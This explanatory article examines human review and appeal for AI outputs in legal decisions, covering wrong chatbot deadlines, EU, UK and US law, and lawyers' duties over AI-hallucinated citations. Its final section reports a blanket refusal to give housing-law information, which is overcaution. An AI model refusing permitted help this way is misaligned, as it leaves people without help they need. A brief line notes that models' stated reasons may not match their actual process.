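# Human review and appeal for AI outputs that inform legal decisions

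## How AI outputs enter legal decisions and why people check them

Human review and appeal are the two main safeguards for people whose legal position depends partly on the work of an AI system. In a review, a person checks the system's output, which may be an answer, a summary, a draft letter, a recommendation or a draft ruling. In an appeal, the person affected asks for a decision to be reconsidered by someone with the power to change it.

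A tenant whose landlord has gone to court to evict her asks the chatbot on a free legal information website how long she has to answer the claim. It replies that she has 20 days. That is the limit for ordinary civil claims where she lives, but the limit for evictions is five days. On day eight she sits down to write her answer and learns that the court has already entered a default judgment, a ruling for the landlord without a hearing because she did not respond. She may have had a good defence, but no judge has considered it.

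### Four routes to a decision

The tenant's wrong number went directly from the machine to the person who acted on it. Legal Aid of North Carolina and the Nevada Administrative Office of the Courts both run public chatbots of this kind for people with family law problems and no lawyer. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) describes how Keith Porcaro, a law professor, audited both with his students. The user of such a tool is often the only person who reads its answer before it takes effect.

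AI outputs can also reach people through an adviser. For example, a volunteer at a housing charity might put a tenant's question to an AI system, read the reply and pass it on by phone. The volunteer may know that evictions have shorter deadlines and notice if the reply gets this wrong, but may not have time to check it carefully when many other people are waiting.

AI outputs also reach courts through lawyers. A lawyer might ask an AI system to draft a defence, receive one with case citations, and sign and file it. The court then treats everything in it as the lawyer's own.

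Lastly, an official or a judge may adopt an output as part of the decision itself, even if the output isn't a draft ruling. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool in Colorado that drafts the follow-up questions unemployment officials send to claimants and employers, so it influences decisions by affecting the facts on file. They also describe a much cruder model that Michigan's labor department deployed in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

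From the tenant to the judge, the people on these routes tend to have more expertise, and mistakes tend to be more binding. A tenant can ignore a chatbot's answer if it looks odd to her, but she can't ignore a judge's ruling.

### Terms

Legal information describes the law and a person's options but leaves the choice to them, as in "Tenants in this county have five days to answer an eviction claim." Legal advice recommends what a particular person should do in their case, as in "File your answer tomorrow and raise the broken heating." Many jurisdictions reserve legal advice to lawyers. California, for example, lets paralegals gather facts and retrieve information but forbids them to give legal advice, as *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) points out.

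The line between legal information and legal advice is harder to hold in conversation than on a leaflet, because a chatbot's users supply their own facts and want an answer that fits those facts. In workshops in August 2023, Cheong and colleagues showed 20 legal experts realistic questions from lay people alongside seven kinds of AI response, from refusing outright to recommending specific actions. The experts generally preferred responses that supplied information, and some wanted the system to ask follow-up questions until the user knew what to ask. Users may not notice the distinction, though. Porcaro thinks people who turn to a legal aid organisation expect more than "just providing information", however the tool is labelled.

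The remaining terms concern the checks themselves. The examples are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior review | A person checks the output before anyone uses or sends it | A supervising lawyer reads an AI-drafted letter before the adviser posts it |
| Sampling review | A person checks a selected share of outputs, usually after use | Quality staff at a benefits agency reread a random share of last quarter's AI-assisted decisions |
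| Hand-over | The AI system passes a user or case to a person | A chatbot user mentions violence at home, and the service connects her to a duty lawyer |
| Appeal | An affected person asks someone with power to change a decision to reconsider it | A claimant refused unemployment benefit asks for a hearing before an administrative law judge |
| Quality threshold | The measured performance a system must reach before it goes into use or stays there | A charity keeps its chatbot offline until it gets 98 of 100 test questions on eviction deadlines right |
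| Serious error | An error that can cost someone a right, a home, money or a deadline | The 20-day answer to a tenant who has five |
| Automation bias | People's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking | A judge signs a draft ruling without opening the file because the last fifty drafts were sound |

### Why ordinary quality control falls short

The tenant usually can't tell that an AI output is wrong, and a corrected output doesn't make up for the faulty one. A manufacturer can test a sample of its goods, keep the share of defects below a limit and replace the faulty items that customers send back, because a customer can usually tell that a kettle is broken and a new kettle makes up for the old one.

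She lost because she missed a deadline. The right number would have saved her defence on day three but would have helped very little on day eight. A court may be willing to set a default judgment aside, but that is a second legal problem for someone who could not get help with the first. Errors of this kind therefore need to be caught before the deadline, which may be only a few days away, and a quarterly audit will come too late for everyone in its sample.

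The tenant also could not see the error, because she did not know the answer and the wrong number looked just like a right one. The service may never learn of the mistake either, since a tenant who loses her home can easily blame the landlord or the court, so complaint counts will understate the problem. Porcaro argues that services should be designed so that when a user misreads an answer or tells a jumbled story, it is not "entirely on them to catch a mistake" before they file.

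The law also differs by place and changes over time. Experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops said that the analysis of property leases varies by location, and noted that ten American states had their own privacy statutes. A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. A chatbot that gets 95% of its answers right across a whole country may be wrong about nearly every eviction in a county that changed its rules in January.

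The last difference concerns accountability more than accuracy. A legal decision needs someone who can give reasons for it, correct it and bear the consequences of getting it wrong. Judges have to justify their rulings, and lawyers can lose their licences. One of the experts thought tools for attorneys were less open to misuse than tools for the public because the attorney bears the ultimate liability. A language model cannot be held accountable in these ways. Putting a person's name on its output provides accountability only if that person has actually examined the output, and automation bias makes that uncertain. Magesh and colleagues describe the concern that humans "in the loop" amount to little more than functionaries.

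### What each safeguard can do that the other cannot

Prior review can prevent harm. If a lawyer changes 20 to five before the reply goes out, the tenant keeps her defence even if she never learns of the mistake. The check protects people who would not have complained, including those who would not have known about a mistake.

The weakness of this kind of review is that the reviewer sees only what the user typed and what the AI produced from it. If the tenant left out that she lives in subsidised housing, where different rules may apply, the draft can look sound. A good lawyer would ask about such facts, but a reviewer with forty drafts to clear does not.

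An appeal lets the affected person supply facts that the file leaves out. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, gives an example in *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), its audit of the programme that pays injured federal employees. A claims examiner had ended a claimant's benefits because the claimant refused a job offer. The appeal established that the refusal was justified because the job did not meet the physical restrictions that the injury required. By then, the claimant had missed more than $83,000 in benefits.

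That sum also shows the problem with relying on appeals, which come only after the damage is done and only from people who know they have been wronged and have the stamina to appeal. Another claimant in the same audit spent four years trying to stop the agency from deducting premiums for the wrong health insurance. Magesh and colleagues report that, as of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for the outcome of a disability benefits appeal, and an estimated 7% died waiting.

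Users of a public chatbot may have nothing to appeal against. The tenant can complain to the service, and the service can correct the answer for later users, but only the court can undo the default judgment. The case for checking answers before use is therefore strongest where no one later in the process can correct a mistake, which is also where such checking is least common because of its cost.

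### The case for tolerating imperfect tools

Requiring a lawyer to read every output before it reaches the public could also do harm. There are too few lawyers the tenant could afford, and without the chatbot she might have had no help at all. And if the queue for review is six days long, a tenant with five days left gets a correct answer too late.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 tenants face eviction claims and none can get a lawyer. Without a chatbot, 300 miss the deadline to respond and default. With one, 100 miss it anyway and another 40 miss it because they relied on a wrong answer, so defaults fall to 140. Anyone who wants to shut the service down because of those 40 would have to justify 160 more defaults overall.

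This is a strong argument, and people who demand perfection from such tools rarely answer it, but its comparison is weak. Some of the 40 would have been fine without the chatbot, because the correct date was on their court papers and they relied on the chatbot's wrong answer instead. The chatbot is also seldom the only possible help. A court could print the deadline in large type on the summons, or staff a phone line. Porcaro says "The answer is not AI or nothing," and wants the tool measured against the other kinds of help the same organisation could offer.

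In Porcaro's Nevada audit, auditors rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. They judged about 46% helpful and actionable, meaning correct and with a next step the user could take, and 1% (about 15 sessions) harmful, meaning incorrect or misleading in a way that might hurt someone who followed the answer. Porcaro says he does not know that anyone has found the right balance between benefit and harm, and he leaves the choice to the courts and charities that run the tools. The access argument supports tolerating errors that are minor or expensive to prevent. It gives much less support for tolerating a wrong eviction deadline, because that error is serious and a person can check the deadline once for each county and each change in the rules.

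### How often people get it wrong without AI

The other reason for patience with AI is that people working without it often do badly. Magesh and colleagues open their paper by citing error rates of 20–40% in the U.S. Department of Labor's workers' compensation system and 44% among denials of SNAP benefits (food stamps). Both figures are worth tracing to their sources, because people are likely to cite figures like these whenever they argue that a machine could hardly do worse.

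The food stamp figure comes from an official measure called the case and procedural error rate, which covers cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended a household's benefits. According to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's annual reporting, each state reviews a monthly statistical sample of these cases, and federal staff re-check part of it. The national rate was 44.12% in fiscal year 2022, which is probably the paper's source. But a case counts as an error even if the decision was correct, as long as the notice was late, unclear or missing required language. For 2023, when the rate was 44.5%, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases.

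So about 17% of the decisions were wrong, well short of 44%. The higher rate also counts faulty notices, and reviewers sample denials and terminations rather than eligible people, so it can't show what share of eligible people were wrongly denied or cut off. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, misread rates above 50% in 14 states as meaning that more than half of eligible people there had been. FRAC correctly notes, though, that an applicant who never gets through to a caseworker for the required interview is recorded as properly denied, so the 17% leaves out some people whom the system failed.

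The procedural faults matter in their own right. In 2023 the states sent no notice in 7% of the cases, and a household that does not know about a decision is poorly placed to appeal it. The human error rate for food stamps also varies widely between states. For fiscal year 2024, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists a national rate of 43.81%, with South Dakota at 7.07% and Georgia at 82.30%.

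The workers' compensation range is harder to trace. Magesh and colleagues cite the 2008 audit, where the closest match is a set of error rates for payments. The programme allowed its district offices an error rate of 20%. Five of the six offices it reviewed in fiscal year 2006 exceeded that, one with a rate of 43%. These rates also combine different problems, since a payment failed if it was inaccurate or if the file lacked documents to support the amount. Among initial payments, 14% had calculation errors and the agency could not verify a further 14%. For the same year, the Department of Labor reported an estimated $703,000 in improper payments, or 0.04% of the more than $1.8 billion the programme paid out. GAO thought this might be too low, partly because the method could not detect payments based on wrong information in the file.

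I would be cautious about using these numbers as a baseline. On the narrower counts, roughly one decision in six or seven was wrong in the two programmes, and neither figure transfers to other work. Comparing the Nevada chatbot's 1% with the 17% doesn't show that the machine does better, because the 1% is the share of answers to general questions that auditors thought might do harm, while the 17% is the share of adverse decisions on real households that reviewers found inaccurate.

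The workers' compensation programme already required an experienced examiner to certify the first payment on every claim before it went out. The 14% with calculation errors had passed that check. An earlier GAO audit, *Office of Workers' Compensation Programs Needs To Improve Procedures* (1984), found that supervisors had reviewed more than half of the erroneous transactions and missed the errors. Neither audit shows how many other errors reviewers caught, so the checks may still have been worthwhile.

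## Finding out what the law requires

The law requires human review or an appeal for some AI outputs and leaves many others to the judgment of whoever runs the system. To find out what it must do, a service or public body can ask whether the output is a decision about a person made without real human involvement, whether EU law classes the system as high-risk, which American rules apply, and whether a lawyer is using the output. As of early October 2026, several of these rules are new and some have not taken effect.

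Two hypothetical cases are useful tests of these rules, the tenant with the wrong deadline and a benefits claimant. An AI system reads the claimant's file and recommends stopping her unemployment benefit because she refused suitable work. An official signs the recommendation without opening the file, which contains a doctor's letter explaining why she could not do the job.

### Does a machine alone take a decision about a person?

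Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive categories.

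Article 22 doesn't help the tenant, because although the chatbot gave her a wrong number, the court made the decision against her. Article 22 probably does apply if the same chatbot also screens people for free legal help and turns some away without a person looking at the refusals. Being refused a lawyer may well affect someone as seriously as being refused a loan. A charity that adds screening to an information tool may not notice that the change probably brings the tool under Article 22.

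Stopping a benefit clearly has a legal effect, so the claimant's position depends on the official who signed. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, covers what that official must do. Under the European regulators' guidelines, which it quotes, human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The report also lists the controls that counted against a finding of "solely automated" in a 2025 Austrian case. These included training for advisers in making independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussion of outcomes with the people concerned and a right to independent review. An official who signs without opening the file would struggle to show that her involvement was meaningful.

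Splitting the work between two organisations does not necessarily avoid the rule. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

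By the same reasoning, a company that sells a benefits office a fraud score, or a legal aid body a score for the strength of a case, may be taking the decision itself even though an official signs it. This extends a ruling about credit, and the Court gave no figure for "strongly". A record of how often officials depart from the score would help to settle whether the company is taking the decision, although officials may follow a score closely because it is usually right.

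*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from the personal data to the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome may be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

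For the claimant, a useful explanation would be that the system treated the job as suitable because it found no medical restriction on file. She could then respond with the doctor's letter. An agency that uses a language model may struggle to give such an explanation, because the model's stated reasons may not match how it produced the output.

Article 22 also creates an awkward incentive, because the right to contest a decision arises only if no human was meaningfully involved. An organisation can therefore remove that right by adding meaningful human review before the decision. Benefits claimants usually have a separate statutory appeal, but someone a charity has turned away may not. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff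 rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It says this is practical advice and not a legal interpretation.

The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a package separate from its changes to the AI Act. Services in the EU should therefore check the current text before relying on it.

### What is different in the United Kingdom?

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

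A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The old law banned such decisions, with exceptions. The new law generally allows them if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The ban still applies in part to sensitive data. An organisation that bases a fully automated decision even partly on health data, for example, needs either explicit consent covering all the personal data it uses or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The claimant's file contains a doctor's letter, so a British benefits office would have to meet one of these conditions to use the letter in a fully automated decision. Ministers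 can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Shoosmiths points out that organisations used to have a reason to involve a person before a decision was made, because this took them outside the ban on solely automated decisions. For ordinary data that reason has largely gone, and human involvement matters mainly for review afterwards. The UK has thus moved some of the protection from prior review to appeal.

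A British organisation that still wants its decisions to count as human should look at the draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the reviewer must be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and must act before the decision is applied to the person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, so rereading a sample of last quarter's decisions would not make them human. In *Human review*, a separate page on AI audits, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log each override with its reasons. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expects a final version later this year. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that a statutory code of practice will follow.

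A person can also object to a public body's use of her data for a public task, whether or not a human took part in the decision. The body must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths argues that in practice this means a human will review at least the purpose and nature of the system, if not the individual decision.

### Is the system high-risk under the EU AI Act?

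The EU AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, two of which matter most for legal decisions.

Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Under Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, dispute resolution counts when its outcome has legal effects for the parties. The claimant's system falls under point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

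The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of what point 8(a) covers and excludes. The point covers tools that draft a judge's reasoning, even in small claims, and tools that analyse the facts of a case and pick out the precedents that apply. It excludes keyword search engines, software that transcribes hearings or removes names from judgments, and chatbots on court websites that tell visitors about procedural steps, documents, deadlines and remedies.

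The chatbot that gave the tenant the wrong deadline is therefore not high-risk, even if the court runs it. A charity's chatbot is even further from the high-risk category because no judicial authority uses it. A charity's benefits calculator is also outside point 5(a) unless the charity runs it on behalf of a public authority. The classification is based on the use of official power, so it doesn't cover tools whose errors cause harm before any official is involved. These include many public legal information tools.

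Providers of these tools still have some duties. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act also leaves EU consumer protection law in place, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Neither rule requires anyone to check the tenant's answer before she reads it.

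#### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
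- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. Many benefits systems do this. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document why it applies.

The Commission's examples show that the exemption is narrow. A system that sorts incoming claims by type is exempt. If it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it loses the exemption, even if court staff later review the recommendation. A developer also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that look minor. The Commission describes a tool that extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the ruling. The fact extraction alone could be exempt, but the combined system is high-risk.

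Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a decision if a person is meaningfully involved in making it. But under the EU's AI Act, a system that recommends an outcome usually stays high-risk, no matter how carefully a person checks its recommendations.

All of these boundaries could still change, because the guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, are a draft.

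#### Oversight, explanation and dates

The duties for high-risk systems depend on an organisation's role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A benefits agency that builds its own tool can be both.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell those affected that it uses the system in decisions about them. Neither article requires a person to approve each benefits recommendation before it takes effect. Recital 61 goes further for judges,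 stating that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision is based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help the claimant prepare an appeal, but the Act does not give her a right to appeal.

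The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The rules apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply either way.

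It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the part of the Act that contains Articles 6, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different part, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply yet. A claimant could ask for an explanation now, and an agency could reply that the Act does not yet class any system as high-risk. If the decision was solely automated, the GDPR gives the claimant a firmer basis for asking.

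### What applies in the United States?

Congress has not passed a general law on automated decisions about people, so the legal requirements depend on who makes the decision and in which state. If a government body takes away a benefit, the Constitution's guarantee of due process applies whether or not AI was used in the decision.

The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a review on paper, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he could have a hearing afterwards and receive back pay if he won. It set out three factors for deciding how much process is due:

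- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The claimant's private interest is strong, because the benefit pays her rent while she looks for work. It may weigh less than the interest of someone on last-resort welfare. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing before the government stops those welfare payments.

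The AI system matters most to the second factor. The Court thought a paper review acceptable for Eldridge partly because disability decisions relied on routine medical reports. But whether a job was suitable may depend on facts that only the claimant knows, and a system that misses a doctor's letter adds to the risk of error. An agency that has never measured how often its AI-assisted decisions are wrong will find it hard to argue that the risk is low. It should also be careful with the figures it does have, since the reversal rates put to the Court in *Eldridge* ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions the parties counted.

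Some invented numbers show how the second and third factors interact. Suppose the agency stops payments on 10,000 claims a year and 800 of those decisions are wrong. Phoning each claimant before payments stop costs $30 per call, or $300,000 in total, and catches 400 of the errors, at $750 per error. Giving every claimant a full hearing costs $600 each, or $6 million in total, and catches 600. The hearings therefore catch 200 more errors than the calls but cost $5.7 million more, or $28,500 per additional error. A court could more easily require the call than the hearing, particularly if a prompt hearing is available afterwards, though it would not decide by arithmetic alone.

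Due process claims of this kind can at least get past the first stage. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claims against state officials over Michigan's automated fraud system to go ahead. But the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants for a benefit have the same protection as people already receiving it. Due process also binds only government, so the tenant has no due process claim against a charity whose chatbot misled her.

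#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act listed legal services among its "consequential decisions" and would have given people a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the Colorado AI Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, but not legal services, which the earlier act covered.

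If a system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation using it must explain the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute defines the human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
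- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in conducting the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors.

The official who never opened the claimant's file would fail this test simply because they did not examine the primary evidence. But the law requires such a review only on request after an adverse outcome, so the benefit can stop before anyone has done one.

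The law excludes a chatbot that provides information if no one markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits using its content in them. It also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that left out the doctor's letter might therefore fall outside the law, although it could harm the claimant as much as a recommendation could.

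Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 an organisation will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. The law applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers a state benefits agency, even though it expressly mentions public benefits.

#### California

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but not legal services or public benefits. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, which leaves out government agencies and most charities. The rules could cover a large landlord's tenant-screening software, but would not cover a charity's eviction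 chatbot.

California's rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A covered business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and generally let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

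For a public chatbot in either state, the rules that reserve legal advice to lawyers may matter more than the new laws on automated decisions.

### What does a lawyer owe when using an output?

A lawyer who uses an AI output has a professional duty to check it, whatever category the system falls into. The American Bar Association set out its view in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). The opinion is advisory because each state enforces its own professional rules, but those rules mostly follow the association's model.

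Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer using a tool to summarize many contracts may not have to read them all if she has already tested it on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors before they file. Lawyers must also supervise staff who use these tools, and they generally need the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter.

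The English High Court took a firm line on false citations in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man through a law centre had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

The Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Possible sanctions range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The Court referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical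 measures, because guidance alone had not been enough.

Testing a legal research tool on a sample is no substitute for looking up the cases. A law centre should assume that a lawyer must check every authority in an AI-drafted document before it goes to court, even if a volunteer or the client produced the draft. An adviser who is neither a lawyer nor supervised by one has weaker duties. In England anyone can give most kinds of legal advice, so her duties may come only from the general law of negligence and her organisation's own standards.

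These professional duties do not give the client a right to have an output reconsidered, but a client harmed by an unchecked draft can complain to the regulator or sue. Judges who use AI are subject to separate court policies.

| Rule | Trigger | Review duty | Appeal duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No general duty of prior review, but meaningful human involvement takes the decision outside the rule | Human intervention and a chance to contest under the contract and consent exceptions; suitable safeguards where a law authorises the decision |
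| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (since 5 February 2026) | The same, with tighter limits for sensitive data | No general duty of prior review | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from 2 December 2027) | Listed uses by courts, dispute resolution bodies and benefits authorities, unless exempt | Competent human oversight, though not necessarily of each output | Explanation under Article 86, whose start date is unclear; no right to reconsideration |
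| US due process | Government deprives someone of a protected interest, such as an existing benefit | Depends on the three *Mathews* factors | Notice and some form of hearing, before or after the decision |
| Colorado's 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) | A system materially influences an adverse decision in a covered area | None before the decision | Human reconsideration on request, where commercially reasonable |
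| California's privacy rules (compliance from 1 January 2027) | A covered business replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | None, but real human involvement takes the decision outside the rules | Opt-out, or in its place an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | An American lawyer uses generative AI in practice | Checking suited to the tool and task; full review of court filings | None |
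| *Ayinde* | A lawyer in England and Wales relies on AI legal research | Check against authoritative sources before professional use | None |

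## Choosing which outputs a person must check

Where the law leaves the choice open, a service has to decide which outputs a person will check. It should decide separately for each kind of question, because the same housing chatbot may tell a tenant where the court is and then whether to sign an agreement giving up her home. The EU AI Act's risk categories are not enough to decide this, since they leave the chatbot that misled the tenant outside the high-risk class. Ratings by type of tool are also too coarse. For example, the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools* (2025), a guide for American courts and lawyers, rates all public-facing tools as "moderate to high" risk.

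### Five tests

One criterion for requiring a person to check an output is how bad the worst plausible error would be. The average error is a poor guide because most wrong answers waste an afternoon, but a few cause someone to lose their home. In Cheong and colleagues' workshops, experts raised stakes ranging from financial liability to deportation and prison.

One way to choose which outputs a person must check is to ask whether anyone could undo an error in time. Canada's federal government builds this test into its rules for automated decisions. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four levels, from decisions whose effects are reversible and brief to those whose effects are irreversible and perpetual. At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision. (Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according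 to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.) For legal information, whether an error can be undone in time also depends on how close the deadline is.

How much checking an output needs depends partly on whether the recipient could notice an error. A tenant who calls a wrong phone number finds out at once, but the tenant with the wrong deadline found out only after the default judgment. A housing lawyer would probably have spotted that error, so an output may need less checking if it goes to a lawyer who will read it than if it goes to a tenant.

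Whether a person must check an output should depend partly on how settled the law is. The University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, an early account of the same workshops, reports that experts were more willing to let AI answer questions with an "objective answer", such as which states have low corporate taxes, than questions that require a lawyer's judgment. But a system can still get a clear rule wrong if the rule has changed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a system that tells a user in 2026 that the *Casey* test for abortion restrictions still applies, although the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A service should treat a recently changed rule as unsettled until someone has confirmed that the system uses the new one.

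The choice should take into account how vulnerable the recipient is. A child, a person with little English or someone with insecure immigration status may lose more from an error and be less likely to spot it. But the service often doesn't know who is asking. One expert described a driver charged with drunk driving who has DACA status, a protection from deportation for some people brought to the United States as children. That status could change the whole approach to a plea bargain, but a chatbot is unlikely to ask about it.

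Adding up scores from each test can hide a serious risk. Canada's federal departments use a similar method in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire worth up to 169 risk points. Questions about impact, including whether the decision is reversible, can add at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 available for questions about data. A system capable of irreversible harm could therefore get a modest score if the rest of the project scores low. Staff are also told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer.

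A legal information service would do better to reverse both choices. If an error would be serious and nobody could undo it in time, a person should check the output before anyone relies on it, even if it does well on the other tests. If the service doesn't know the answer to one of the tests, that should count against choosing a lighter level of review.

### Four levels of control

At the strictest level, a person does the task without AI. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts wants final decisions about housing, family relations and incarceration kept from AI "even if humans are in the loop". It takes the same view of judging witness credibility, and warns that even an AI-written first draft can sway a decision-maker subconsciously. This level suits questions that depend on judgment, or on facts that only a conversation will bring out. But if a service reserves a question for people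 and nobody is available, it will end up refusing to help. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* credits the reply "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" for its caution but still marks it as failing the user.

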